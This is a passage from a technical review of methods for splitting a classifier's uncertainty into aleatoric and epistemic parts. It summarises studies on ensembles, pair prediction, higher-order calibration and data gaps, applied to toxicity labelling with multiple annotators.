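They compared two ways of splitting uncertainty. The entropy formula requires the two parts to add up to the total, so an input with the maximum aleatoric estimate must have an epistemic estimate of zero. The alternative, Gaussian logits, goes back to Kendall and Gal and doesn't require the parts to add up to a fixed total. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each label's raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances across several sampled networks, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means.

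To score a method, the researchers correlated its confidence (the negative of each uncertainty estimate) with its accuracy across the runs of an experiment. Their disentanglement error measures how far four of these correlations are from their ideal values:

DE = ¼ (|r(aleatoric, size)| + |r(epistemic, size) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, noise)|)

Here "size" and "noise" refer to the first two experiments. The published formula lacks the ¼, but the published scores are too small to be sums. A perfect method scores 0. For comparison, the method described at the start of this section, which reports its total uncertainty as both estimates, scores 0.5 if that total follows accuracy perfectly, because two of the four gaps are then 0 and two are 1.

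The researchers tested four methods on small photographs, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings. Besides dropout and ensembles of ten networks, they used DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and Flipout, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight. These are the average errors:

| | Entropy formula | Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|
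| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| DropConnect | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Flipout | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The entropy formula scored better than Gaussian logits with every method, but only slightly better than 0.5, and its four scores are too close to rank the methods. Gaussian logits did no better than using the same number for both estimates. Their aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.98 with label noise, but their epistemic estimate also correlated with the noise, at 0.73 or more. With the entropy formula, the epistemic estimate's correlation with noise was about 0.6, when it should have been near zero.

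Results also varied widely between datasets. With the entropy formula, errors on the small photographs were between 0.30 and 0.35. On the brain recordings, which are scarce and noisy, every combination of method and formula had an error above 0.55. Harm labels are noisy too, so errors for a toxicity classifier may be higher than those on the photographs.

All the methods failed the experiment with the missing class. An aleatoric estimate should do no better than chance there (an AUROC of 0.5), but for the ensemble with the entropy formula, the average was 0.743 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.741 for the epistemic one. The researchers suspect that the network's internal representation of the unfamiliar class overlaps with those of familiar ones. They left this experiment out of the disentanglement error because its result may depend on more than how the uncertainty is split. That is a fair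 reason, but the missing class is also the closest of the three manipulations to a new coded insult, so a good disentanglement error is weak evidence about that case.

The aleatoric estimate also changed with the amount of training data, although the photographs were no less ambiguous. When Mucsányi and colleagues increased the training data from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.084. Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen the same pattern. But when de Jong and colleagues experimented on CIFAR-10, the estimate usually rose with more data, probably because of how long they trained the networks. They had noticed that networks trained on small samples learned too little, which inflated the aleatoric estimate, so they trained on a quarter of the data for 400 passes instead of 100. So many passes over a few examples probably encourage memorisation,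 which makes each network overconfident and its entropy too low. Developers of a harm classifier could therefore make the examples in a small dataset look more or less contested by changing the training schedule.

A later version of the paper adds a smaller test on ImageNet, with ensembles of three networks. The entropy formula's epistemic estimate reacted less to label noise than two alternatives did in this test, but the aleatoric estimate still reacted to the amount of data. All these results are averages over whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that these averages don't show whether the split works for an individual example, which is what a moderator would need to know.

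### Texts and faces in 2026

In newer work on text, Mukherjee and colleagues tested part of this with Credence by changing how they trained the aleatoric estimate and checking whether the epistemic one also changed. The aleatoric estimate's correlation with disagreement was 0.79 when they trained on disagreement labels and 0.52 when they trained without them. The epistemic estimate's correlation with disagreement stayed between 0.28 and 0.29. This rules out interference from that change in training, but the researchers kept the texts, votes and amount of data the same, so the experiment can't show whether the epistemic estimate would stay the same if people disagreed more.

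Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, studied GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels and three to five annotators per comment. They kept the language model RoBERTa fixed and sampled 30 versions of its final layer, adding random noise during training so that the samples approximate a Bayesian posterior. They checked whether the emotions that annotators disputed most also had the highest average aleatoric estimates. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.29 for an ensemble of five final layers. The 0.49 is based on only 23 emotions, so its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.78, and a correlation across emotions doesn't show whether the method can find the disputed comments within each one. Surprisingly, training on majority labels gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.56, than training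 on vote shares. The researchers also added training data in steps, but they scored those runs by accuracy and F1, not by how the two estimates changed.

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) then tested both estimates on photographs of faces from FERPlus, which has ten votes per face on eight emotion categories. They first tried sampling only the final layer, as they had with text, but the epistemic estimates didn't respond to unfamiliar images. So they fine-tuned five complete networks on majority labels and applied the entropy formula.

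| | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with annotator disagreement | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| AUROC for detecting corrupted images | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Each estimate did better on its own task. The difference in the first row is statistically reliable, but both estimates followed disagreement closely, and they were almost equal in the second row. Both rose when the researchers corrupted the images. A single network trained on the vote shares, without splitting uncertainty into two kinds, reached 0.67 for disagreement but barely detected corruption.

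The researchers argue that even a partial separation is useful for deciding what to do with an image. Their system rejects images with a high epistemic estimate, and reports a face as ambiguous if its epistemic estimate is low and its aleatoric estimate is high. When they set it to reject 70% of corrupted images, it kept 18% of the ambiguous clean faces, compared with 10% for a system based on a single confidence score. They count this as a success, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic estimate evidently tended to be higher for ambiguous faces than for corrupted images. A moderation team with the same problem would send satire to be labelled before the coded insult.

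The epistemic estimate also failed to detect a more natural change. On faces from another dataset, accuracy dropped from 86% to about 71%, but the AUROC for telling the new faces from the old ones was only 0.54. Inoshita and Ueno regard this as desirable, because the two datasets are fairly similar and a good detector shouldn't strongly flag small differences. But it also means the estimate gave almost no warning that the classifier's error rate had roughly doubled. Some of the extra errors may come from differences in how the two datasets were labelled.

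Using votes to measure aleatoric uncertainty also has a problem, which de Jong and colleagues raise about this dataset. People may disagree about a face because the emotion is ambiguous, or because the features that reveal it are hard to find. In the second case a classifier would also need more data to learn those features, so disagreement and true epistemic uncertainty would rise together. The same could happen with an insult that only some annotators recognise.

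### Epistemic calibration

Epistemic calibration, Hoarau's check of a belief's mean against the actual share of positive labels, needs only one trained model and a labelled test set. He also gives an equivalent condition that involves the spread:

E[(r − φ)²] = Var(φ)

Here φ is the probability given by a randomly chosen member of an ensemble, and r is the share of positive labels among inputs for which the members give the same set of predictions. In words, the members' average squared distance from r should equal their average squared distance from their own mean. The measured error is the average gap between these two quantities over groups of inputs with similar predictions.

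This looks like a test of whether the epistemic estimate has the right size, but expanding the left-hand side shows that it isn't:

E[(r − φ)²] = (r − φ̄)² + Var(φ)

The variance appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition holds whenever the mean φ̄ equals r, regardless of the spread. On evenly split satire, four members pass if they all give 0.5, and also if two give 0.05 and two give 0.95, just as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both passed.

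The check can catch an error that all members share. If they all give the coded insult 0.05 and annotators call it harmful 95% of the time, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is zero. But the check groups messages by their predictions, so the insult would be averaged with every harmless message that all members also scored 0.05. If the group holds one insult for every hundred harmless messages, the insult hardly affects the average.

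In Hoarau's experiments on artificial data, the error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) rose almost tenfold as he added noise. It fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Both noise and a lack of data can raise the error, so a team can't tell from the error alone which one is responsible. On CIFAR-10, converted into ten yes-or-no tasks, dropout and DropConnect did well, and the random forest did worst among the methods for which he designed the measure. A Bayesian logistic regression that was almost perfect on the artificial data came second to last in that group. A team could use the measure to check a classifier's probabilities, but not to test whether its epistemic and aleatoric estimates separate.

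### A proposed test for a toxicity classifier

No published study seems to have run the full set of manipulations on toxicity or hate speech data. Yadav asked whether a moderation model's uncertainty follows disagreement, and several studies have correlated ensemble entropy or the outputs of separate heads with annotators' votes. None removed the examples of one kind of text and measured the effect on both estimates. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are predictions.

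The team would use the Civil Comments texts that have at least ten votes. Many of these texts also have labels for the groups they mention. The team would train an ensemble on the vote shares and then make three changes, one at a time.

**Thin data.** The team removes 50%, 90% and then 99% of the training comments about one target group, and replaces them with comments that have a similar mix of votes but are about other subjects. The size of the training set, the overall share of toxic comments and the number of training steps stay the same. The test comments about the group don't change, so neither does the disagreement about them.

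**Flipped votes.** The team restores the removed comments and flips each vote with a known probability r, in both the training and the test data. If a share p of annotators would call a comment toxic, the new share is p + r − 2pr. With r at 10%, a 95-to-5 split becomes 86-to-14, and its entropy doubles from 0.29 to 0.58 bits. An even split does not change.

Flipped votes are artificial noise because every comment has the same chance of a flip, whereas real disagreement depends on the content. The team also varies the share of truly contested comments in the test set from 10% to 40%, choosing contested and agreed comments on equally common subjects. It doesn't vary their share in the training data, because using fewer contested examples there would also give the classifier less data about such comments. Ten votes per comment are enough to sort them roughly. If "contested" means at least three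 votes in the minority, the team would miss 11% of evenly split comments and wrongly include 7% of those with 90% agreement.

| Change | Comments scored | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove most examples about one group | About that group | Rises | Stays the same |
| Remove most examples about one group | About other subjects | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Flip 10% of votes | 95-to-5 comments | Stays about the same | Rises from 0.29 to 0.58 bits |
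| Flip 10% of votes | Evenly split comments | Stays about the same | Stays at 1 bit |
| Raise the contested share from 10% to 40% | Whole test set, on average | Stays the same | Rises from 0.36 to 0.57 bits |

The last row assumes that the contested comments are evenly split and that the others divide 95 to 5.

Whether the epistemic estimate "stays about the same" in the rows for flipped votes depends on the measure. If a classifier has effectively seen 100 votes on comments like this one, the mutual information should be about 0.007 bits however those votes are divided. The variance of its estimated vote share would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0012, because the share is harder to estimate when the vote is closer. A team that uses the variance measure should expect a small increase and would need more votes to cancel it.

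In the first row's experiment, a pretrained language model may still predict the votes well from its pretraining after the team has removed 99% of the examples about the group. If so, its epistemic uncertainty hasn't risen, and an estimate that stays low is correct. The team should therefore measure how far the predictions have moved from the held-out votes before it judges the estimate. The most informative comments about the group are those on which annotators agree, like the coded insult, because they have a clear answer but few training examples. The entropy formula may fail on these comments even with an ideal ensemble. Complete ignorance gives an average entropy of 0.72 bits, so the aleatoric estimate for a 95-to-5 comment could rise from 0.29 towards 0.72 as the examples are removed.

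The team should also score two dummy methods, one that outputs total uncertainty as both estimates and one that outputs random numbers. A real method that can't beat both has not separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The experiments would need relatively few training runs, because De Jong and colleagues found that four levels of each manipulation gave an error within about 0.05 of the figure from ten levels. Four levels of removal and four of flipping, with the unaltered dataset shared between them, make seven versions of the training data, or 35 fine-tuning runs for an ensemble of five. Changing the share of contested comments in the test set requires no training.

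## What a single prediction cannot reveal and repeated labels can

Tomov and colleagues prove in a few lines that no estimate based only on a classifier's prediction can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so we don't need to test this experimentally for each classifier. Collecting more than one label for the same message gets around this limit.

### The proof

Take any prediction p, for instance a 0.5 probability of harm.

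1. Suppose annotators split exactly as the classifier predicts, so p* = p. The divergence KL(p*||p) is then zero.
2. Suppose instead that every annotator chooses the label the classifier considers least likely. The divergence is then −log₂ of that label's probability. With two labels, this probability is at most 0.5, so the divergence is at least 1 bit.
3. A formula that uses only p gives the same result in both cases, because p is the same.

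A prediction of 0.5 is exactly right if people split evenly, and wrong by one bit if everyone would say "harmful". No function of the prediction, including entropy and distance from 0.5, can distinguish these cases. The possible error is even larger for confident predictions. A prediction of 0.05 is exactly right if 5% of people would say "harmful", but wrong by 4.3 bits if everyone would.

The proof shows that both cases are possible, but not how often each occurs. A moderation team that had counted votes on old messages might know that most messages scored 0.5 are contested and could guess accordingly, but it would have learned that from the votes rather than the score.

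### Why the usual methods work when there is one right answer

Researchers usually test uncertainty estimates for language models on questions with a single correct answer, where the estimates do well. Tomov and colleagues explain this by noting that if everyone agrees on the label, p* puts all its probability on that label, so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it.

High entropy then guarantees a large divergence. With two labels, an entropy of at least 0.88 bits means that neither label has a probability above 0.7. That includes the correct label, so the divergence is at least 0.51 bits.

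Low entropy makes a small divergence likely, though not certain. An entropy below 0.29 bits means one label has a probability of at least 0.95. The divergence is at most 0.07 bits if that label is correct and at least 4.3 bits if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss can't make many mistakes this large. For example, if the average loss is 0.2 bits and half of the predictions are this confident, at least 91% of the confident ones must be right.

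The same argument applies to ensembles. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so strong disagreement between members implies high entropy and therefore a large divergence. But when people can disagree about the label, high entropy no longer implies a large divergence. If half the members give a message a probability of 0 and the other half give it 1, mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit, but the average is 0.5, which is exactly right for satire that people are evenly split on.

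The problem arises because a moderation queue contains both clear and contested messages, and nobody has marked which is which. Contested labels alone would not cause it. If every message divided annotators evenly, a prediction near 0.5 would be nearly right and a confident one would be badly wrong, so entropy would again be informative, but with the opposite meaning.

### Near-random results on ambiguous questions

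To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several valid answers and an estimate of p* for each. They started from two existing sets of ambiguous questions and counted the English Wikipedia passages that gave each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

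The tests covered six language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A method's score is the chance that it gives the higher estimate to whichever of two questions has the larger true divergence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, one of the methods, samples 30 answers, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the entropy of the groups. The probes are small models trained to use a language model's internal activations to predict the divergence. Every question in TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one right answer.

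| | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information had the best average score on TriviaQA but fell to chance on MAQA*. The methods did slightly better on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, several estimates ranked the errors backwards, as we would expect if high entropy there means the model has learned the true distribution of answers. Better models can make this worse. On MAQA*, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The smaller model often had not learned any of the answers, so its entropy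 still reflected missing knowledge.

The size of the collapse depends partly on how the researchers estimated p*. A model that always answers "oxygen" diverges widely from the Wikipedia counts, even if it has learned that heat and fuel are also correct. Instruction-tuned models often gave only one answer. Other text collections gave similar proportions, so the estimates don't depend much on the choice of Wikipedia, but nobody has shown that an ideal model would answer in those proportions. This objection applies less to harm labels, because the classifier is supposed to predict the share of annotators who choose each label.

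The proof covers only functions of the prediction. It doesn't apply to a distance from the training data, which uses another input, or to a separate head trained on annotators' votes, which has additional supervision. It doesn't apply to the probes either. Their weak results are experimental evidence about those particular probes and don't rule out a better one. The success of any of these methods depends on whether the additional input or training carries information about how people would vote.

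### Two words for seven quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that much of the confusion arises because researchers have only two words for the many quantities they want to discuss. They find seven quantities in the most popular account, which goes back to Kendall and Gal and related work.

| Word | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy the prediction would still have after unlimited training data |
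| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that generates the training data |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the labels used for evaluation |
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the members' predictions now |
| Epistemic | Fall in the prediction's entropy between now and unlimited data |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the distribution over the model's weights |
| Epistemic | Mutual information |

These can differ a great deal for a harm classifier. For example, training on majority votes can drive the entropy of the prediction towards zero even when annotators disagree. The coded insult from the moderation queue shows the same problem for the epistemic quantities. If the classifier gives it a 0.05 probability of harm now and would give it 0.95 after unlimited data, the entropy of the prediction is 0.29 bits in both cases. The fall in entropy is therefore zero, although the current prediction is 3.8 bits away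 from the label distribution.

In an earlier workshop version, Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that average entropy estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and that mutual information estimates the reduction. If the members represent the model's beliefs about its own final state, average entropy is the best estimate of the remaining entropy under squared error, but it can still be far off. For a classifier with no information about the coded insult, average entropy is 0.72 bits and mutual information is 0.28. Unlimited labels would actually reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.29, a fall of 0.71. Average entropy, the aleatoric estimate, is therefore 0.43 bits too high, and mutual information, the epistemic estimate, is too low by the same amount. The two errors always match in size because the estimates add up to the same total as the true values.

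Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead, and defining a prediction's uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. With the penalties from Yadav's moderation example (5 for leaving up a toxic comment and 1 for removing a harmless one), uncertainty is highest when a sixth of raters object, rather than half. This gives a team a principled way to choose a measure, but the team still has to estimate how much of the uncertainty more labels would remove.

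The critique is weaker against papers that define which quantity they mean, as Tomov and colleagues do. But it explains how two studies can both report that a method measures epistemic uncertainty even though they tested different things.

### Agents that can ask questions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the two categories don't suit language-model agents. An agent can ask a question or look something up, which changes the information its answer depends on. If a moderation agent starts with only the last message of a conversation, its uncertainty may be aleatoric given that message alone, but epistemic given that it can fetch the rest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made a similar argument about engineering models.

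Kirchhof and colleagues want research on three alternatives to a pair of numbers: detecting what a user has left unsaid, including what the task is; working out which follow-up questions are worth asking; and having the agent explain in words which possibilities remain, why it can't decide between them, and what would help. A moderator would find "I can't tell whether this quotes the comment above" more useful than an epistemic estimate of 0.4 bits.

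They also acknowledge, against their own position, that the old terms remain useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label, and that numbers are better when another program has to act on the output. A team with a labelling budget is close to the first case, and a filter that automatically routes thousands of messages is close to the second. In both cases, the practical lesson is to state what information the classifier and the annotators each have, because the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves when that information changes.

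### Two raters per message

Suppose a classifier scores every message in two groups 0.5. In the contested group, annotators are evenly split on each message. In the mixed group, annotators agree on each message, and half are harmful and half harmless, but the classifier can't tell which are which.

If we collect one label per message, half the labels in each group will be "harmful", so the score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both groups. We can't tell the groups apart this way, however many messages we label. Now let two randomly chosen annotators label each message separately.

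| | Contested group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled "harmful", with one label each | 50% | 50% |
| Both raters say "harmful" | 25% | 50% |
| Both raters say "harmless" | 25% | 50% |
| Raters disagree | 50% | 0% |

Two raters disagree half the time on messages in the contested group and never on messages in the mixed group. The chance that they would agree on all ten of ten messages from the contested group is about one in a thousand.

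Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If m is the average share of annotators who would say "harmful" and D is how often two raters disagree, the variance of the votes splits into

m(1−m) = D/2 + V

Here D/2 is the average variance of a vote on a single message, which is aleatoric. V is the variance of p* between messages that the classifier scores alike, which is epistemic because a better classifier could tell those messages apart. If raters disagree on 30% of the messages scored 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.10. A group in which 60% of messages split raters evenly and 40% are clear would give these figures.

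Datasets with several votes per text already contain this information. If h of n raters called a comment harmful, the share of disagreeing pairs among them is 2h(n−h)/[n(n−1)]. The average of this share over many comments is an unbiased estimate of D, even with two or three votes per comment. By contrast, averaging the entropy of three votes gives an underestimate, no matter how many comments we include. A team could therefore divide Civil Comments into bands by a classifier's score and calculate V for each band without buying new labels.

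### Learning to predict both answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two people's answers to the same item. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by peeking, so the more a student's guess changes, the less they knew.

For a label y, let p̂(y) be the model's probability that one annotator chooses it, and let p̂(y | y) be the probability after the model has learned that another annotator chose it. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

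V̂ = p̂(y) × [p̂(y | y) − p̂(y)]

In the contested group, one annotator's "harmful" label doesn't help predict the next label, so the probability that the next is "harmful" stays at 0.5 and V̂ is zero. In the mixed group, one "harmful" label raises that probability from 0.5 to 1, so V̂ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once trained, the model can calculate V̂ for a new message without any human label, because the first answer can be hypothetical.

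Johnson and colleagues prove that a model's predictions for pairs are calibrated if and only if the model is "second-order calibrated", meaning that among messages it treats alike, p̂ equals the average of p* and V̂ equals its variance. The average squared distance between p̂ and p* is then V̂, which limits how often p̂ can be far off. If V̂ is 0.0005, the true share of "harmful" votes lies within 10 percentage points of the prediction for at least 95% of such messages. The limit is loose, though. If V̂ is 0.01, the margin is 45 points, so the range for a message scored 0.5 runs from 5% to 95%.

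The guarantee depends on calibration, which training encourages but doesn't ensure. For yes-or-no labels, Johnson and colleagues also give a version that works with a badly calibrated model, using a separate set of items with two labels each. Write each label as 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". For every item in the set, the method multiplies the model's two errors, (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂). Because the annotators answer independently, this product is on average

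(p* − p̂)²

With a single label, the average squared error also includes an aleatoric term, which was the flaw in training an epistemic head on the model's errors. Two labels on the same message give two errors, which the method multiplies together. If the model scores a message 0.5, this product averages zero for satire that annotators split on evenly and 0.20 for an insult that 95% of them would call harmful. The product for a single message is very noisy, so the method averages over many messages and adjusts the model's variance estimates to match.

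The resulting margins require no assumption about how p* varies from item to item. Johnson and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem ruled out such margins for data with one label per item. The margins do assume that new items resemble the double-labelled set, and they hold for a randomly drawn item but not necessarily for every kind of item.

### How pair prediction did on photographs

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They compared the epistemic variance each method predicted with the actual squared distance between its predicted probabilities and the annotators' vote shares, summed over the ten classes. One of the methods, SNGP, is a network that approximates a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model. In a harder version of the test, they added classes to make the labels more random and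 scrambled the middle of each picture so that the networks would learn less.

| | Original: predicted | Original: actual | Harder: predicted | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
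| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate didn't change. Pair prediction's estimate closely tracked the increase. The other methods also trained on both labels, but as separate examples, so they had no information about which labels belonged to the same photograph. Pair prediction's estimates also stayed close to the actual error within groups of images with similar predicted variance, where the average gap was 0.009 for pair prediction with SNGP and 0.039 for the ensemble.

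This is the strongest result so far for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, though the test photographs were similar to those used in training. The models sometimes overfitted the small dataset and predicted negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this. Nobody seems to have published the same test on toxicity or hate speech labels.

Another experiment tested missing context. A model learned to cross a frozen lake from experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model was shown the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, two expert routes for the same lake still avoided the same place, and the model learned from such pairs that it was missing information. It then kept to routes that were safe wherever the patch was. A harm classifier that sees one message while its annotators read the whole conversation is in a similar position.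 Pair prediction would count the missing context as epistemic uncertainty. That is correct in the sense that the information exists, but more examples of isolated messages wouldn't supply it.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two labels to any number. Its predictor outputs a mixture of label distributions. For the contested group, the right mixture is "every message at 0.5", and for the mixed group it is "half at 0 and half at 1". A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all items that receive the same mixture, the true label distributions occur in the proportions that mixture gives.

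The usual entropy formula is then correct on average. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the average entropy of the mixture equals the average of H(p*) over the items with that prediction. The mutual information equals the average divergence of those items' label distributions from their mean. The theorem requires no assumptions about the data, and the model doesn't have to be flexible enough to represent p*. If the classifier is too crude to tell two kinds of message apart, the difference between their label distributions counts as epistemic uncertainty.

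To check calibration, a team needs several independent labels per item. Two are enough if the team measures aleatoric uncertainty by variance, which depends only on the average of p* and of its square. Measuring it by entropy takes more. For example, suppose half the messages in one group have a p* of 0.2 and half have 0.8, while in a second group 64% have 0.5, 18% have 0 and 18% have 1. Two raters disagree 32% of the time in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.72 bits in the first and 0.64 in the second. Three raters would also produce the same pattern of votes in both groups, so the team needs at least four labels per message to tell them apart.

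The method also works with an existing classifier. The team groups messages by score, collects several labels for a sample from each group, and uses the vote shares observed in the sample as that group's mixture. By the paper's formula, about 1,000 messages with two labels each are enough to estimate the distribution of label pairs in one group to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ten groups would take about 20,000 labels. Only this calibration sample needs repeated labels, so the rest of the training data can stay as it is. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a budget between more messages and more labels per message.

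They tried this on CIFAR-10H with a network trained on single labels. The error in the aleatoric estimate fell as the number of labels per photograph rose, and the improvement was clear with more than two labels. The photographs with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly odd angles and tight crops that people recognised easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and annotators had disagreed about them.

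### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods' guarantees apply to groups of items that the model treats alike. A coded insult can therefore go unnoticed among harmless messages with the same score, as it did in Hoarau's check. With one insult for every hundred harmless messages scored 0.05, the epistemic variance for the group is only about 0.008, which is correct for the group but doesn't help find the insult. Even a predictor that gives every message the same mixture, and so can't distinguish between messages, can be perfectly higher-order calibrated.

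The labels must also be independent draws from the same pool. If annotators see each other's answers, they will agree too often, and contested messages will look like clear ones the classifier has failed to learn. Careless assignment can cause the same error. Suppose half the pool always calls satire harmful and the other half never does. If a platform sends each message to two people from the same half, they will never disagree, and evenly contested satire will look like the mixed group. Asking one person twice would also cause this error. So would collecting two answers from a language model, unless the goal is to predict that model's answers.

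With properly drawn pairs, a high V means the classifier is treating different messages as alike. The cause may be too few examples, missing context or a model that is too crude, so a team still has to find out whether more labels would help. A high D means people disagree about individual messages, but it doesn't show why. Two raters will disagree half the time if each annotator is torn over a borderline case, if the pool consists of two equal camps with opposed values, or if everybody clicks at random. Even if everyone would agree after reading carefully, two raters who each slip on 5% of messages will disagree on 9.5% of them. Asking the same people again could identify the two camps, but only annotators' reasons could show whether the other annotators had been careless or had found the concept of harm vague.

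## Gaps in the training data and systems optimised against the classifier

Pairs of labels measure a classifier's epistemic uncertainty only for the kinds of message that annotators see. If a kind of harm never appears in a platform's ordinary traffic, labelling more of that traffic teaches the classifier nothing about that harm. This gap matters more when another system searches for actions that the classifier rates as safe, because the search can find harmful actions of a kind missing from the training data.

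### Ignorance that more of the same data leaves in place

Suppose the coded insult is spreading on a few forums, but nobody has posted it yet on the platform whose comments train the classifier. The developers have heard of the word and think it is equally likely to be a slur, which 95% of annotators would label harmful, or an in-joke, which only 5% would. Labelling another million comments from the platform wouldn't change those odds, since none of them uses the word in its new sense. A single label on an example from the forums would move the odds to 95 to 5 in favour of whichever meaning the label supported.

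Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a proof on this kind of case. The construction has two regions. All the training data lie at X = 0, the ordinary traffic, and the missing kind of message lies at X = 1. A hidden fact J, equally likely to be 0 or 1, decides which label most annotators give at X = 1 but has no effect on labels at X = 0. If Y is a label at X = 1 and D is the training data, then

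I(J; Y | D) = 1 − h(ε) bits

where ε is the share of annotators who go against the majority and h(ε) is the entropy of that split. The left-hand side is the mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The size of the training set doesn't appear on the right, so the value is the same after ten comments or ten million. With ε at 5% it is 0.71 bits, and the other 0.29 bits are aleatoric.

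One label from the forums reduces the 0.71 bits of uncertainty to 0.17 on average, and three labels reduce it to 0.02. If annotators were unanimous, the first label would remove all of it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts instead of two.

| | Satire | Coded insult, present in the traffic but not yet labelled | Coded insult, absent from the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
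| Epistemic, removable with more of the same traffic | 0 bits | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| Epistemic, removable only with data from elsewhere | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

In practice, a kind of harm may be very rare rather than absent. More traffic then helps eventually, but the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to how often such messages occur. If one comment in a million used the insult, Young's bound implies that 600,000 labels on randomly chosen comments would still leave at least a quarter of the 0.71 bits on average. A team that searched for comments containing the word could get a better result with three labels.

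More ordinary data can even increase the ignorance. Young shows that a new observation Z reduces the epistemic part by

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

on average. The first term is what Z reveals about the hidden fact. The second is what Z would reveal about it to someone who already knew the label Y. For data from outside the gap the first term is zero, so the reduction can't be positive. It is exactly zero in the two-region case. In a simulation where nearby points were correlated, the epistemic part rose by a quarter as the sample grew from 2 to 32 examples, though from a very low level.

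### Two definitions that conflict

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both:

1. Take the two-region case with unanimous annotators. Anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit.
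2. If epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, the whole bit is epistemic.
3. No amount of training data reduces it, so if epistemic uncertainty is what training data remove, none of the bit is epistemic.
4. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the bit must then be aleatoric, which contradicts step 1.

One reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data that somebody could collect, not just by more of the same data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already made the distinction relative to what the modeller can do, and Young accepts that the two definitions agree once any data are allowed. But in practice people still work with the narrower meaning. Teams respond to high epistemic estimates by sampling more of the same traffic, and researchers validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. An estimate that correctly stayed high for the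 missing insult would look faulty in such a test.

The proof is therefore mainly about terminology, and it adds little for anyone who already states which data they can collect. In practice, it helps distinguish when to collect more of the same data from when to collect a different kind, which can't be done with a single estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Agreement without knowledge

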